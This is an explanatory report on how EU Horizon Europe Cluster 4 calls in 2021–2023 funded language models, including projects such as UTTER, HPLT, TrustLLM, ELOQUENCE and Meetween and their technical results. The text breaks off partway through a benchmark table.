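# Natural language understanding and advanced language technologies in Horizon Europe Cluster 4

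## How EU research funding reached language models in 2021 and 2022

Natural language understanding is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to work out what people mean when they speak or write. The European Union funds it partly through Cluster 4 of Horizon Europe, its research and innovation programme for 2021–2027. Cluster 4 covers digital technology, industry and space. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Commission opened a EUR 20 million Cluster 4 funding topic called "Natural Language Understanding and Interaction in Advanced Language Technologies".

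This topic, HORIZON-CL4-2023-HUMAN-01-03, belongs to the funding round after 2021–2022, though people sometimes place it in the earlier one. Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2023-HUMAN-01-03* (2022), a page from a network of national funding advisers, gives 7 December 2022 as the publication date and 29 March 2023 as the deadline. In 2021 and 2022, the Commission funded language models under extended reality and data management, where few people would look for them.

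### From work programme to grant

Every grant in Cluster 4 starts with a work programme, a European Commission document that sets out what can receive money and how much, usually for two years. The *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2021-2022* (2021) runs to 512 pages for this cluster alone. It has six "destinations", or broad aims, which are divided into calls, and the calls into topics. Applicants compete for individual topics, each with its own number, text, budget and deadline. In the topic number HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01-13, for example, CL4 is the cluster, HUMAN is the destination ("a human-centred and ethical development of digital and industrial technologies"), 01 is the call and 13 is the topic.

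In each topic text, the Commission describes the outcomes it hopes for and the kind of work it wants, and groups of universities, companies and institutes write their own proposals. Independent experts score these, and the Commission funds them in order of rank until the money runs out. The 2021 HUMAN call had EUR 206 million for 24 topics and drew 206 proposals, according to Ideal-ist's *eXtended Reality Modelling (RIA)*. Of these, 137 passed the quality threshold. Together they requested EUR 673 million, more than three times the budget, which left many good proposals without funding. The call opened in June 2021 and closed that October. The Commission announced the evaluation results in March 2022 and expected to sign the first grants by June, about a year after the call opened.

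A topic also has a technology readiness level (TRL) and a grant type, which show applicants how finished the result should be. TRLs run from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (system proven in use). A research and innovation action (RIA) funds new knowledge or the testing of a new technology, and covers all eligible costs. An innovation action (IA) funds work closer to market, and companies normally have to cover at least 30% of their costs themselves.

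Some topics also carry the name of the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership, an agreement between the Commission and Adra, an association of companies and researchers in those fields. Both sides help to set research priorities and commit money. The partnership does not award the grants, so applicants to a partnership topic still apply to the Commission. Industry gets a say in which topics exist, in return for a promise to invest. To press companies to keep that promise, the Commission ran a pilot in 2021 in some partnership topics close to the market, where it cut the share of costs it would cover for companies to 60%.

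### Language models in 2021, and the languages they served badly

Until about 2018, a team that wanted to translate text and sort complaints from praise usually built two separate systems and trained each on examples labelled by hand. With pre-trained language models, developers instead start by training one large neural network on huge amounts of unlabelled text. They hide a token (a word or piece of a word), have the network guess it, and adjust the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its guesses improve. Two designs were common by 2021. Encoder models such as Google's BERT use the text on both sides of the hidden token, which makes them well suited to classification and search. Decoder models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 use only the preceding text to predict the next token, so they can write.

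That first stage costs the most. Afterwards, developers can fit the model to a particular task with far fewer examples. They can train only an adapter, which is a small set of parameters added to the network. Or they can use prompting, which means putting instructions and a few examples into the input and requires no training.

The same method works across languages, up to a point. When one network is trained on text in a hundred languages, some of what it learns from one carries over to the others, so a model adapted to product reviews with English examples will do passably on Finnish ones. This was very helpful for low-resource languages such as Maltese, which have little digital text or speech to train on and were not going to get large labelled datasets. But the benefit is uneven. Most text on the web is in a few major languages, and models tend to be weaker in languages that make up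 little of their training text.

European researchers had worried about this gap since well before GPT-3. In 2018 the European Parliament called for a large, long-term funding programme for language technology. The European Language Equality project, which Dublin City University and the German AI research centre DFKI led in 2021 and 2022, then drew up a plan for one. Its researchers surveyed the tools and data available for each language and found English far ahead, while many regional and minority languages had almost nothing. Their goal was "digital language equality" by 2030, meaning that every European language would have the technology it needs to stay in use in a digital age. The plan did not provide funding, so anyone who wanted to act on it through Cluster 4 still had to find a topic to apply to.

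### Two topics with other names

EU research funding had no obvious route to language models in 2021 and 2022. No topic title in the version of the work programme that the European Commission adopted on 23 August 2021 contains the word "language". Some titles cover trustworthy AI, bias, disinformation and internet search, but language work appears only in the topic descriptions. For instance, a EUR 14 million topic on remote meetings lists transcription and translation among the features that applicants could choose to support.

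Two topics are known to have paid for language models. Both closed on 21 October 2021.

| | eXtended Reality Modelling | Technologies for data management |
|---|---|---|
| Number | HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01-13 | HORIZON-CL4-2021-DATA-01-03 |
| Grant type | Research and innovation action | Innovation action |
| TRL, start to end | 2 to 5 | 5 to 8 |
| Budget | EUR 14.5 million | EUR 30 million |
| Expected grant per project | About EUR 4.8 million | About EUR 5 million |
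| AI, Data and Robotics Partnership | No | Yes |
| Language project | UTTER | HPLT |

Extended reality (XR) is an umbrella term for virtual reality, augmented reality and mixtures of the two, but the scope of the XR Modelling topic begins with machine translation, speech recognition and personal assistants. It then describes large pre-trained multilingual models that can handle a language with little or no training data and can translate, summarise or transcribe with the same network. The Commission asked for "pre-trained eXtended Reality models" that would adapt to many languages, domains and styles, and for trials of them in settings such as media, online meetings and learning. It did not define how an XR model would differ from a language model, so a team that built language models could fairly take the topic as open to it. Eighteen consortia applied, and the Commission expected to award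 three grants.

Unusually, the topic required each project to pass at least 20% of its funding to outsiders, known as third parties, through small competitions it ran itself, with a ceiling of EUR 300,000 per recipient. On a grant of the expected size, that minimum comes to nearly EUR 1 million. The aim was to try the models in more fields than one consortium could cover, and to bring in smaller organisations that would never lead an EU project themselves.

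The data management topic was less obviously about language. The Commission wanted practical tools for cleaning, labelling, describing and linking data, so that organisations could share it more easily. It mentioned language only in passing, listing data in multiple languages as one of the difficulties and telling applicants to link up with projects that handle linguistic data, such as the European Language Grid, an online platform for language tools.

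### UTTER: meetings and customer service

UTTER stands for Unified Transcription and Translation for Extended Reality. CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, lists it as a research and innovation action under the 2021 HUMAN call. A job notice from one of the partners, Instituto de Telecomunicações, gives the exact topic as XR Modelling (*B-0042-25*, 2025). UTTER's *Extending Tower to the speech modality* lists five consortium members: the University of Amsterdam (the coordinator), the University of Edinburgh, Instituto de Telecomunicações in Portugal, and two companies, NAVER LABS Europe and the translation firm Unbabel. The project went through three yearly rounds of prototypes, and its second reporting period ended on 30 September 2025, which suggests it started in autumn 2022.

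The team set out to build an assistant for multilingual online meetings and a tool for customer service agents who do not share a language with the customer. The meeting assistant would translate each speaker into the listener's language, summarise the discussion and note who had agreed to do what. Instituto de Telecomunicações' *Unified Transcription and Translation for Extended Reality UTTER* describes the more demanding technical aims behind both tools. Speech translation had to run in real time and take account of intonation, which can change what a sentence means. Every statement in a meeting summary had to be traceable to something in the meeting. The systems also had to indicate how uncertain their outputs were.

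The team planned to take pre-trained models that combined speech and text, and fit them to new languages and subjects with adapters and prompting. Its CORDIS report, *Unified Transcription and Translation for Extended Reality*, uses the term "XR" loosely. It states that "these large pre-trained XR models are soon to become a commodity" right after a sentence on BERT and GPT-3, neither of which has anything to do with virtual environments. The team complained that these models centred on English, handled mostly text, made things up, leaked private information, and came from developers who did not let others inspect or reproduce the training.

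Some of UTTER's models cover many languages. Its speech model, mHuBERT-147, covers 147. The project also produced Tower, a language model for translation, and Spire, which extends Tower to speech. The team later trained EuroLLM, a family of general models for all the EU's official languages. UTTER's two prototypes covered fewer languages because the project had chosen six working languages: English, French, German, Portuguese, Dutch and Korean. None of these is among the languages that the European Language Equality project was most worried about.

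The evidence that UTTER's research was good is fairly strong. Its models won several open competitions in which teams translate or transcribe the same material, including one for speech in low-resource languages in 2023 and one for chat translation in 2024. CORDIS also lists 160 publications and over 1.7 million downloads of models and datasets, and Unbabel built a commercial translation service on Tower. The evidence about the assistants is less clear. The team showed them at user days and evaluated them, but it put forward research results, arguing that a project at a low technology readiness level (TRL) should be judged on those.

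In 2023 UTTER offered third-party funding of up to EUR 60,000 each to research organisations and small companies for six to nine months of work on "large pretrained language models". That description no longer mentioned extended reality (XR), but at least one winning project, DFKI's *SignReality*, was much closer to XR than either of UTTER's own prototypes. Its researchers spent eight months on an augmented-reality app that lets deaf users place an animated German sign language interpreter next to whoever is speaking.

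VOXReality, another project that CORDIS lists under the same call, followed the XR wording more closely. It combined language models with computer vision for virtual conferences and for theatres, where a spoken line would trigger both a translation and a visual effect.

### HPLT: from web archives to models

High Performance Language Technologies (HPLT) applied under the data management topic, which suited it fairly well because its main product would be a very large, clean, free collection of text in many languages. The team also proposed to train models on the datasets, partly to rate each dataset by how much it improved them. Users would then not have to guess which datasets were good.

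*HPLT* (Aulamo, Bogoychev and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-year project that started in September 2022. Charles University in Prague coordinated it. The other partners were the universities of Edinburgh, Oslo, Helsinki and Turku, the Spanish language technology company Prompsit, and two national computing organisations, CESNET in Czechia and Sigma2 in Norway. The EU contributed EUR 3,880,688, according to Research.fi's *High Performance Language Technologies*, less than the EUR 5 million that the Commission had expected a project to need. The individual shares add up to that total without Edinburgh, which has no sum listed, presumably because the United Kingdom had not yet joined Horizon Europe.

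The team's first report, CORDIS's *High Performance Language Technologies*, covers the period to February 2024. The team began with about 1.85 petabytes (1,850 terabytes) of saved web pages from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, two non-profits that copy the public web. Raw web pages make poor training text because they contain menus, spam and pornography, and the same passage can appear thousands of times. The team therefore removed duplicates, applied cleaning rules, blocked a list of known adult sites and anonymised the bilingual part of the collection, where sentences are paired with their translations. Version 1.0 of the datasets was soon followed by 1.1 and then 1.2, which fixed a bug in the removal of duplicates.

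The team then trained BERT-type encoder models for 75 languages, all in the same way so that users could compare them. It also worked on a smaller number of decoder models, which can generate text: a Finnish family called FinGPT, Norwegian models, and Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model for Finnish, English and computer code. Models for all the official EU languages, with up to 71 billion parameters, were still in training. The report gives two slightly different counts for translation, 18 low-resource languages paired with English in one place and 14 language pairs in another.

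All of this used about 10 million hours on graphics processors, first for cleaning and then for training. Even at a euro an hour, this would have cost more than twice the project's EU grant. The team applied separately for time on national machines and on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that belongs to EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that owns and allocates time on Europe's largest public supercomputers. A Cluster 4 grant of this size can pay researchers for three years, but training a large model also requires a successful application for computing time.

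In early tests, the 75 encoder models did as well as existing alternatives or better, and they covered more languages. The team wrote that catching up with the world's largest models would take more work and follow-up projects. It also wrote that it could release its models openly, but the source data only in limited form unless EU countries changed their laws.

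## What the call of December 2022 asked for

Topic HORIZON-CL4-2023-HUMAN-01-03 had language technology in its title, so teams building language models no longer had to apply under extended reality or data management. The topic takes up about three pages of the European Commission's *Horizon Europe* work programme for 2023 and 2024, which the Commission adopted on 6 December 2022.

### Budget and competition

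The Commission set aside EUR 20 million and expected to fund three research and innovation actions at EUR 6–8 million each. EUR 7 million of the total came from NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund, according to the budget table in a later edition of the European Commission's *Horizon Europe*. Projects had to start at TRL 2, where a technology is still an idea, and end at TRL 5, where it works in a realistic test. The 2021 topic on XR Modelling had the same TRL range, but its grants were about a third smaller.

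The topic drew 27 proposals, according to Ideal-ist's *Natural Language Understanding and Interaction in Advanced Language Technologies*. With three grants available, each proposal had about a one in nine chance of funding, compared with one in six for XR Modelling. If every team asked for EUR 6–8 million, the requests totalled eight to eleven times the budget.

Low quality explains only some of the rejections. Across the whole HUMAN call, 135 of 203 proposals passed the quality threshold. If the same share passed here, about 18 of the 27 were good enough to fund, and the Commission could pay for one in six of those. Some neighbouring topics were even more competitive, such as extended reality, where 57 teams competed for four grants. The Commission announced the evaluation results on 31 July 2023.

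### Outcomes, application areas and research

The Commission expected every project to contribute to four outcomes:

1. Language models that take account of context, hold long-term general knowledge and derive meaning, so that systems can reason and interact better.
2. Multilingual models that keep bias under control, learn from smaller collections of text, use computing power efficiently and respect "European values".
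3. AI systems built on new multilingual pre-trained models that have absorbed knowledge from many languages and cultures, through both text and speech.
4. Wider use of language technology by European companies, in all the official EU languages and in others that are "socially and commercially relevant".

The Commission did not list those other languages. Catalan, Welsh, Arabic and Turkish could all qualify, so applicants had to make their own case. The outcome on company use does not quite fit the technology readiness level, because a prototype at TRL 5 still needs a good deal of work before anyone can sell it.

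Applicants then chose one or both of two application areas. One was interaction between people and machines, with smart assistants, dialogue systems and "content generation models" as examples. The Commission wanted these systems to be multimodal, meaning they would use more than one kind of input, such as speech and gestures. The other was communication between people who speak different languages, through live translation, interpreting or subtitling. Context matters in both areas. For example, the French word "avocat" means either "lawyer" or "avocado", and a subtitling system will rarely confuse the two if it knows whether the scene is set in a courtroom or a kitchen.

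Applicants also had to take on at least one of four lines of research. The first was to build models that draw on facts from databases and ordinary text, and on information about the situation and the time. These models would also keep learning after their initial training, which is difficult because training a network on new material can erase some of what it learned before. The second was to improve large pre-trained multilingual models so that they covered many languages and developers could more easily add new ones, including low-resource languages, by reusing what the models had learned from others. The third was to develop methods for controlling bias and for training and running models with less data, time and energy. The fourth was to combine symbolic knowledge (explicit facts and rules that a person can read) with the patterns stored in a network's parameters, so that systems could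 reason across cultures.

A team could therefore win with a speech translator for small languages or with an English-speaking assistant connected to a database, as long as it made a good case for the wider outcomes. The Commission had planned to guarantee a grant to the best proposal in each application area, but it dropped that rule before the call opened, so all three grants could go to the same area.

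### Duties for every project

Whatever their topic, the winning projects had to measure their progress with numerical targets and benchmarks, show example uses, and make their research data easy to find and reuse. The Commission also expected them to share results through the AI-on-demand platform (an EU-funded website for AI tools and datasets), the Language Data Space (an EU scheme for exchanging language data), and national efforts such as Open GPT-X (a German project to build large language models).

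The call asked for "communicable results" but did not require consortia to release their models, so a company in a consortium could easily keep a model to itself.

Finally, each team had to set aside time and money for an open innovation challenge on natural language understanding. A separate EUR 4 million topic would fund the challenge. The funded teams could compete in it but could not win prize money, since they already had grants.

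### What "European values" meant

The Commission came closest to defining trustworthy language AI in the second outcome, where it explained in parentheses what it meant by European values. The table pairs each item in those parentheses with the work the Commission asked for elsewhere in the topic.

| Value | Related work |
|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | A research line on controlling bias, and an instruction to all applicants to pay attention to gender and other biases |
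| Reliability and trustworthiness | Partly covered by research on giving models factual knowledge |
| Robustness in legal, ethical and technical terms | None |
| Privacy | None |
| Interpretability and explainability | None |
| Security and safety | None |

The list in parentheses is a weak definition because it includes "trustworthiness" itself, and the Commission set no test that a model would have to pass on any of the items. The list also omits efficiency and language coverage, though both have research lines of their own. CORDIS's *Natural Language Understanding and Interaction in Advanced Language Technologies* reproduces the description of the work without the outcomes, and privacy, safety and explainability do not appear on that page.

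Bias is the one value that the Commission clearly turned into a task, and it asked only for "bias-controlled" models. Slator, a news site for the translation industry, reported this as "unbiased", a much stronger requirement that probably nobody could meet.

The Commission was more demanding in other topics of the same call. Applicants for a EUR 35 million topic on efficient and trustworthy AI had to explain how they would handle privacy and intellectual property in their data. They also had to record where the data came from, to show that they complied with laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The language topic has no paragraph on these points, although language models usually learn from web pages that contain personal details and copyrighted text.

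A reasonable defence is that the European Commission was dividing the work. In its April 2022 draft, *Cluster 4* (2022), it planned a separate topic for 2024 called "Explainable and Robust AI", with about EUR 30 million, and told applicants to build on the language projects. That would put specialists on the problem, but only after the language teams had made many of the decisions that determine how easy a model is to inspect.

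### What the Commission left out

The topic does not mention misuse, so researchers were not asked to consider whether someone could use their models to write scams or propaganda, or to prevent the models from producing such text. The same call had a EUR 10 million topic on disinformation, but it was mainly about helping journalists and the public deal with manipulated content.

The Commission also did not ask for models that follow instructions. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a question may get more questions in reply. Developers have to train it further before it answers helpfully or refuses a harmful request. In early 2022, OpenAI had described one way to do this, in which people rank a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. The nearest equivalents in the topic are "enhanced interaction skills" and "natural behaviour", which describe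 the desired result without specifying a method.

The call's omission of details about computing power has the most practical consequences. The Commission wanted models that used less of it, but did not specify a model size or a number of processor hours, and did not mention EuroHPC. Even at a euro an hour, HPLT's processor time would have cost more than the largest grant available under this call, so a team that wanted to train a large model from scratch would have to find the machines elsewhere. The emphasis on efficiency suggests that the Commission hoped for a cheaper approach than simply building larger models. A grant of this size could fund substantial work on adapting existing models to new languages.

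In its April 2022 draft of the topic, the Commission wanted proposals to include expertise from the social sciences and humanities. In the final version it asked for computational linguistics instead, but still expected teams to control gender bias and build systems that reason across cultures.

### Was the call already out of date?

The topic opened eight days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and closed about two weeks after the company released GPT-4. Because of this timing, readers might assume that the call was a response to ChatGPT or that ChatGPT had made it obsolete.

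| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2022 | The Commission's first draft has no topic of this name |
| 1 April 2022 | The second draft contains the topic, nearly in its final form |
| 11 October 2022 | Near-final drafts leak after EU countries approve them |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Commission adopts the work programme |
| 8 December 2022 | The topic opens |
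| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March 2023 | The topic closes |

The language topic was drafted before ChatGPT was released, so it could not have been a response to it. In the January version of the European Commission's *Cluster 4* (2022), the AI section lists four topics, none of them about language, and "language understanding" appears only at the end of the title of a data topic. Two months later, the new topic had been added. All four outcomes in the April draft match the final version word for word, including the parenthesis on European values, as do three of the four research lines, including the one on large pre-trained multilingual models. The expected grant size was also the same, and the budget was EUR 19–21 million.

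Between April and December, the Commission removed an option for projects to pass on grants of up to EUR 200,000 to outside teams. It added the requirement to join the innovation challenge and the instruction on gender bias. It also added "factual-based" to the kind of knowledge that models should use, "reasoning" alongside "natural behaviour", and "content generation models" to the examples of interactive AI.

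Those last additions were probably not a reaction to ChatGPT, even though they suit a system that wrote fluently and often got facts wrong. Science|Business' *Horizon papers* (2022), which accompanied the October leak, reported that EU countries had already approved the drafts, although some changes to the digital cluster were still possible. The Commission would have had to rewrite the topic in the six days between ChatGPT's release and the adoption of the work programme. It also did not need ChatGPT to learn about text generation, because GPT-3 had been writing passable articles, with plenty of errors, since 2020.

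The Commission had identified the right technology well before the public became interested in it. The criticism that the call was out of date is fairer for assistants. More than a million people had tried ChatGPT by the time the topic opened, and a team starting from TRL 2 would need years to reach a tested prototype of something similar. The text also seems dated because it lacks material on misuse and instructions. In early 2022, people could still think of a language model as a component that researchers would build into other systems, and few expected the public to use one directly.

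Much of the rest of the call remained relevant after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT did not translate live speech at launch, and it was weaker in languages with little text online. It was also expensive to run, and OpenAI did not let outsiders inspect the model. European researchers could still do useful work on all of these problems.

The wording was also loose enough for applicants to take account of new models. After the topic opened, they had almost 16 weeks to consider how ChatGPT affected their plans, but only 15 days to do the same for GPT-4. Some may have started their proposals much earlier. Science|Business published leaked drafts because it thought it unfair that only well-connected researchers saw them, and a consortium with the April version could start work almost a year before the deadline.

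## The three projects funded and what they produced

The Commission had planned three grants, and CORDIS lists three matching projects under the 2023 HUMAN call: TrustLLM, ELOQUENCE and Meetween. *ELOQUENCE*, a page from the Italian research institute ICAR-CNR, gives the exact topic for the ELOQUENCE project. The three teams made different technical choices.

| | TrustLLM | ELOQUENCE | Meetween |
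|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Train a new model for the Germanic languages | Adapt open models for spoken dialogue | Build speech models for meetings |
| Coordinator | Linköping University, Sweden | Telefónica Innovación Digital, Spain | A small company in Rome |
| Start | 1 November 2023 | 1 January 2024 | 1 January 2024 |
| End | 31 October 2026 | December 2026 | Probably December 2027 |

The end date for Meetween is a guess, based on a benchmarking challenge it plans to run until then. TrustLLM received EUR 7 million, according to Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company that took part. Linköping University (2023) put the sum at around SEK 70 million, which was closer to EUR 6 million at the time. If the Commission spent its whole EUR 20 million, the other two projects shared about EUR 13 million.

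### TrustLLM: a new model for the Germanic languages

TrustLLM had the most ambitious aim of the three projects, with its team promising "the most powerful and trustworthy LLMs in Europe", trained on more text than any earlier European model, in CORDIS's *Powering European languages in AI*. Its 11 partners included AI Sweden, which collected the data and trained the models, and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Some partners later joined OpenEuroLLM, a larger European project.

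The team first built TrustLLM Trove, a set of tools for turning web pages into training text. The tools add quality filters and language identification to existing open-source software, according to the project's mid-term report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. Language identification matters because some Germanic languages look alike but have very different amounts of text available. *Family Matters* (Kunz, Debess and Simonsen, 2025) reports that FineWeb-2, a public collection of web text, contains 27 billion tokens of Danish and 95 million of Faroese. If a program mislabelled 1% of the Danish as Faroese, there would be almost three times as much mislabelled Danish as real Faroese.

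Although the call had not asked for it, the team also designed its text extraction to comply with EU rules on text and data mining, which let website owners opt out of having their pages copied for this purpose.

By April 2025, the team had trained a model with 7.8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens, covering 17 Germanic languages and variants. Researchers estimate the computing needed to train such a model by multiplying parameters by tokens by six, because each token requires about two operations per parameter to run through the network and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

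6 × (7.8 × 10⁹) × (2.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ operations

The team had said it would push the limits of European exascale computing. An exascale computer does 10¹⁸ operations a second, so at full speed it could finish this training run in about 30 hours. A single Nvidia A100, a common training chip, would take roughly 240,000 hours at a realistic 40% of its top speed. At a euro an hour, the run would cost about €240,000, a small part of the grant, although failed runs and experiments usually add a lot. A project under this call could therefore afford to train a model of moderate size, but not one of the largest.

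The mid-term report names one model that TrustLLM's outperforms, Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in July 2023. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, mostly English, using an estimated 8.4 × 10²² operations. TrustLLM used about 28% more computation and concentrated on Germanic languages, so its model would be expected to do better in Danish or Icelandic.

Llama-2 7B was also an easy model to beat. *TrustLLM*, a set of slides by the project's coordinator (Heintz, 2024), compares about a dozen models in seven Germanic languages, and Llama-2 7B came last in every one. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which was a year old by the time of the mid-term report, did better in all seven. Meta had used nearly seven times as much computing on it as TrustLLM used on its own model.

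The team wrote in its mid-term report that, apart from academic papers, it had not yet produced anything beyond the state of the art. The public outputs listed in CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe* include data pipelines, training code, adapters and test sets, but no model weights, which outsiders need to repeat the comparison with Llama-2. The grant has ended, but the team has until the end of December 2026 to submit its final report.

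Some of the money went toward a model anyone can download. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) lists TrustLLM among its funders, alongside OpenGPT-X, the German project the Commission had mentioned in the call.

TrustLLM also worked on instruction following, which the call had left out. Heintz described a website where contributors rewrite English prompts so that they sound natural in seven languages, including Icelandic and Faroese. The target was 1,000 prompts per language. Heintz pointed to earlier research in which 1,000 good examples were enough to make a model noticeably better at following instructions.

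### Adapters for Icelandic and Faroese

For the smallest languages, TrustLLM relied on adapters, mainly a kind called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. With LoRA, developers leave a matrix W unchanged and add a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

The "rank" is the width of the thin matrices. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million numbers, but a rank-8 correction to it needs only about 33,000, so training takes far fewer computing resources.

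In *Train More Parameters But Mind Their Placement*, Kunz (2024) tried this on Icelandic with a small Llama model of 1 billion parameters, training adapters on 12.5 million tokens of web text and then having the model summarise radio news. The main measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a summary with that of a reference text. The best adapter raised the score from 53.4 to 65.6. Putting one example summary in the prompt, without an adapter, raised it to 64.7. Combining the two methods raised it to 69.1.

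Adapters worked best in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Small adapters in the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, made the model worse at using long prompts. With five examples in the prompt, the score fell from 64.0 to 55.4. Kunz suspected that training on short passages was the cause. The study covers one small model and one task, with no human ratings, so it is a useful guide for developers but does not prove that the adapted model writes good Icelandic.

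Faroese is harder, with only about 70,000 speakers. Kunz and two Faroese specialists, whose earlier work is among TrustLLM's publications, began with small English models and trained them on related languages, then on Faroese. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one correct and one corrupted. A model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Models trained on Icelandic before Faroese did best on this test. For reading comprehension, no single language was reliably best.

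The adapted models had at most 360 million parameters, yet on average they did better at Faroese grammar than Apertus, a Swiss model with 8 billion. Apertus was slightly ahead on comprehension. The small models produced no recognisable summaries until Kunz and colleagues trained them on 151 examples written by another AI model. A small model can therefore learn Faroese grammar quite well and still be of little practical use.

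### EuroEval: tests for European languages

TrustLLM's tests may well outlast its model. The project extended ScandEval, an existing set of tests for Scandinavian languages, and renamed it EuroEval. By the mid-term report it had seven tasks in eight languages:

- classifying texts, for example as positive or negative
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical
- finding the answer to a question in a passage
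- picking out names of people, places and organisations
- summarising
- answering questions about the world
- common-sense reasoning

EuroEval tests both main types of language model, encoders and decoders. It first trains encoders on some examples of the task, and gives decoders a few examples in the prompt. The software repeats each test ten times with different samples, so that a model cannot rank first because of one lucky sample. Anyone can install it and test a model with one command.

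EuroEval's weak point is its use of translated questions. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, found that EuroEval had grown to 18 languages but that several of its Icelandic tests were machine translations of English ones, including MMLU, a large collection of American exam questions. Scores on such tests depend partly on knowledge of the United States and the ability to process clumsy Icelandic.

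### ELOQUENCE: speech for existing models

ELOQUENCE decided to build on existing language models rather than train a new one. According to CORDIS's *Helping AI decipher complex dialogues*, the team planned to use "public-domain" models such as ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA, although neither was in the public domain. By the mid-term report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the team planned to improve open-source models, which outsiders can download and modify.

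These models mostly handle text, so the team had to find a way to give them speech. The older solution is to transcribe the speech first and pass on the text, but then the language model inherits every transcription error and loses the speaker's tone of voice. ELOQUENCE researchers instead connected the two systems directly:

1. A speech encoder, such as OpenAI's Whisper, turns each second of sound into 50 vectors (lists of numbers).
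2. The software joins every five neighbouring vectors into one, which leaves ten per second.
3. A small network called a projector converts each joined vector into the format that the language model uses for its own tokens.
4. The language model receives these vectors together with a written instruction, such as "Transcribe speech to text", and writes the answer.

The projector is simple. *Performance evaluation of SLAM-ASR* (2024) defines it as E = Linear(ReLU(Linear(Z))), where Z is the joined vector and E is the vector passed to the language model. Each "Linear" step multiplies its input by a matrix of trained parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

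In *MEUSLI*, Concina, Fong and colleagues (2026) trained projectors for 28 European languages on 7,622 hours of speech, using a single graphics processor. They kept Whisper fixed and connected it to either EuroLLM or Apertus. In the smallest version, they trained about 17 million parameters in the projector and 1.4 million in a LoRA adapter.

The table shows word error rates on Common Voice, a public collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.

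| Language | Whisper alone | With EuroLLM-9B | With Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 7.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| German | 8.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Estonian | 37.7 | 28.0 | 28.8 |
| Maltese | 98.4 | 48.6 | 48.7 |
| Breton | 154.3 | 80.8 | 73.4 |
| Irish | 216.5 | 83.2 | 88.6 |

The gains are large, but transcripts in Irish and Breton are still useless. The comparison also favours the new system, because the researchers had trained it on other Common Voice recordings. They ran a second test on recordings from a 2025 conversational speech competition, which they had kept out of the training data. In that test, Whisper on its own did better in all six languages they compared. In German its error rate was 20.8%, against 38.5% with EuroLLM-9B. This is a problem for a project about dialogue, because people who phone a call centre speak spontaneously rather than reading out prepared sentences.

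Recognition of Breton improved much more when the researchers replaced Whisper's standard encoder with one already adapted to the language. With only two and a half hours of Breton training data, the error rate fell to 24.5%. For very small languages, the encoder seems to limit accuracy more than the projector does.

Concina and colleagues also made progress on a problem from the call, how to teach a model something new without erasing what it had already learned. When they trained the projector on Ukrainian, its error rate in Spanish rose from 4% to 90%. Mixing in 1,000 old samples from each original language brought Spanish back to 5% and made Ukrainian only slightly worse.

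Brunel University's *ELOQUENCE* describes the ELOQUENCE project's four planned pilots, which cover smart homes, bias detection, customer service and support for call centres. The call-centre pilot includes emergency services, where the AI would monitor the conversation while a person stays in charge. The team has published related research on detecting stress in a voice and on working out the usual steps of a conversation from many examples. The latter could be used to warn a call handler who had forgotten to ask for an address. By June 2025, the team had defined requirements and success measures for the pilots and begun to integrate the software, but had no results from real calls to report.

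### Meetween: models for meetings

Meetween addressed much the same problem as UTTER's meeting assistant. In its CORDIS objective, the team promised live speech-to-speech translation, summaries and virtual assistants for online meetings. Two assistants, Agentar and Butler, were still in development in mid-2025, according to Meetween's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS.

Meetween's main model is SpeechLMM. The *Llama-SpeechLMM License Agreement* restricted the first version to academic, research and educational purposes. Version 2.0, released on 31 July 2026, has a licence that allows commercial use. Meetween's *SpeechLMM v2.0 XL 30B* lists four sizes, from 1.7 billion to 30 billion parameters, and official support for ten of the EU's 24 official languages.

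The team built the three larger versions of SpeechLMM 2.0 on Qwen Omni, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that already handle text, sound and video. It added a lip-reading encoder and trained adapter layers to connect the parts, much as ELOQUENCE did with its projector. This is a sensible use of a limited grant. But Meetween had set out to defend "a European vision for AI", and Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so the team cannot check what went into the model.

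Meetween's second major output is Mumospee, a dataset that the mid-term report calls a model in places. Meetween's *Mumospee* describes over 590,000 hours of speech in 35 languages, 25 of which the team counts as EU languages. The team compiled the dataset from existing public ones, and the first release contained only descriptions of the recordings and scripts for downloading them. Meetween's *Mumospee V2* adds European Council events and public meetings from YouTube, which are closer to what a meeting assistant would have to handle.

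The most carefully documented result is *MCIF* (Papi, Züfle and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that follow instructions about speech, video and text. It contains 21 recorded conference talks in English, about two hours in total, and 79 more for summarisation. Professional linguists transcribed the main talks, experts wrote at least ten questions about each, and translators produced versions in German, Italian and Chinese. Some questions can be answered only from the audio or only from the slides, and some have no answer.

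The benchmark has 13 tasks in four groups: transcription, translation, question answering and summarisation. The researchers tested 23 models from 2025 or earlier. All but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The table shows transcription word error rates for four of the models.

| Model | Clips of about 16 seconds | Full talks |
|---|---|---|
| Phi4-Multimodal | 6.8 | 39.2 |
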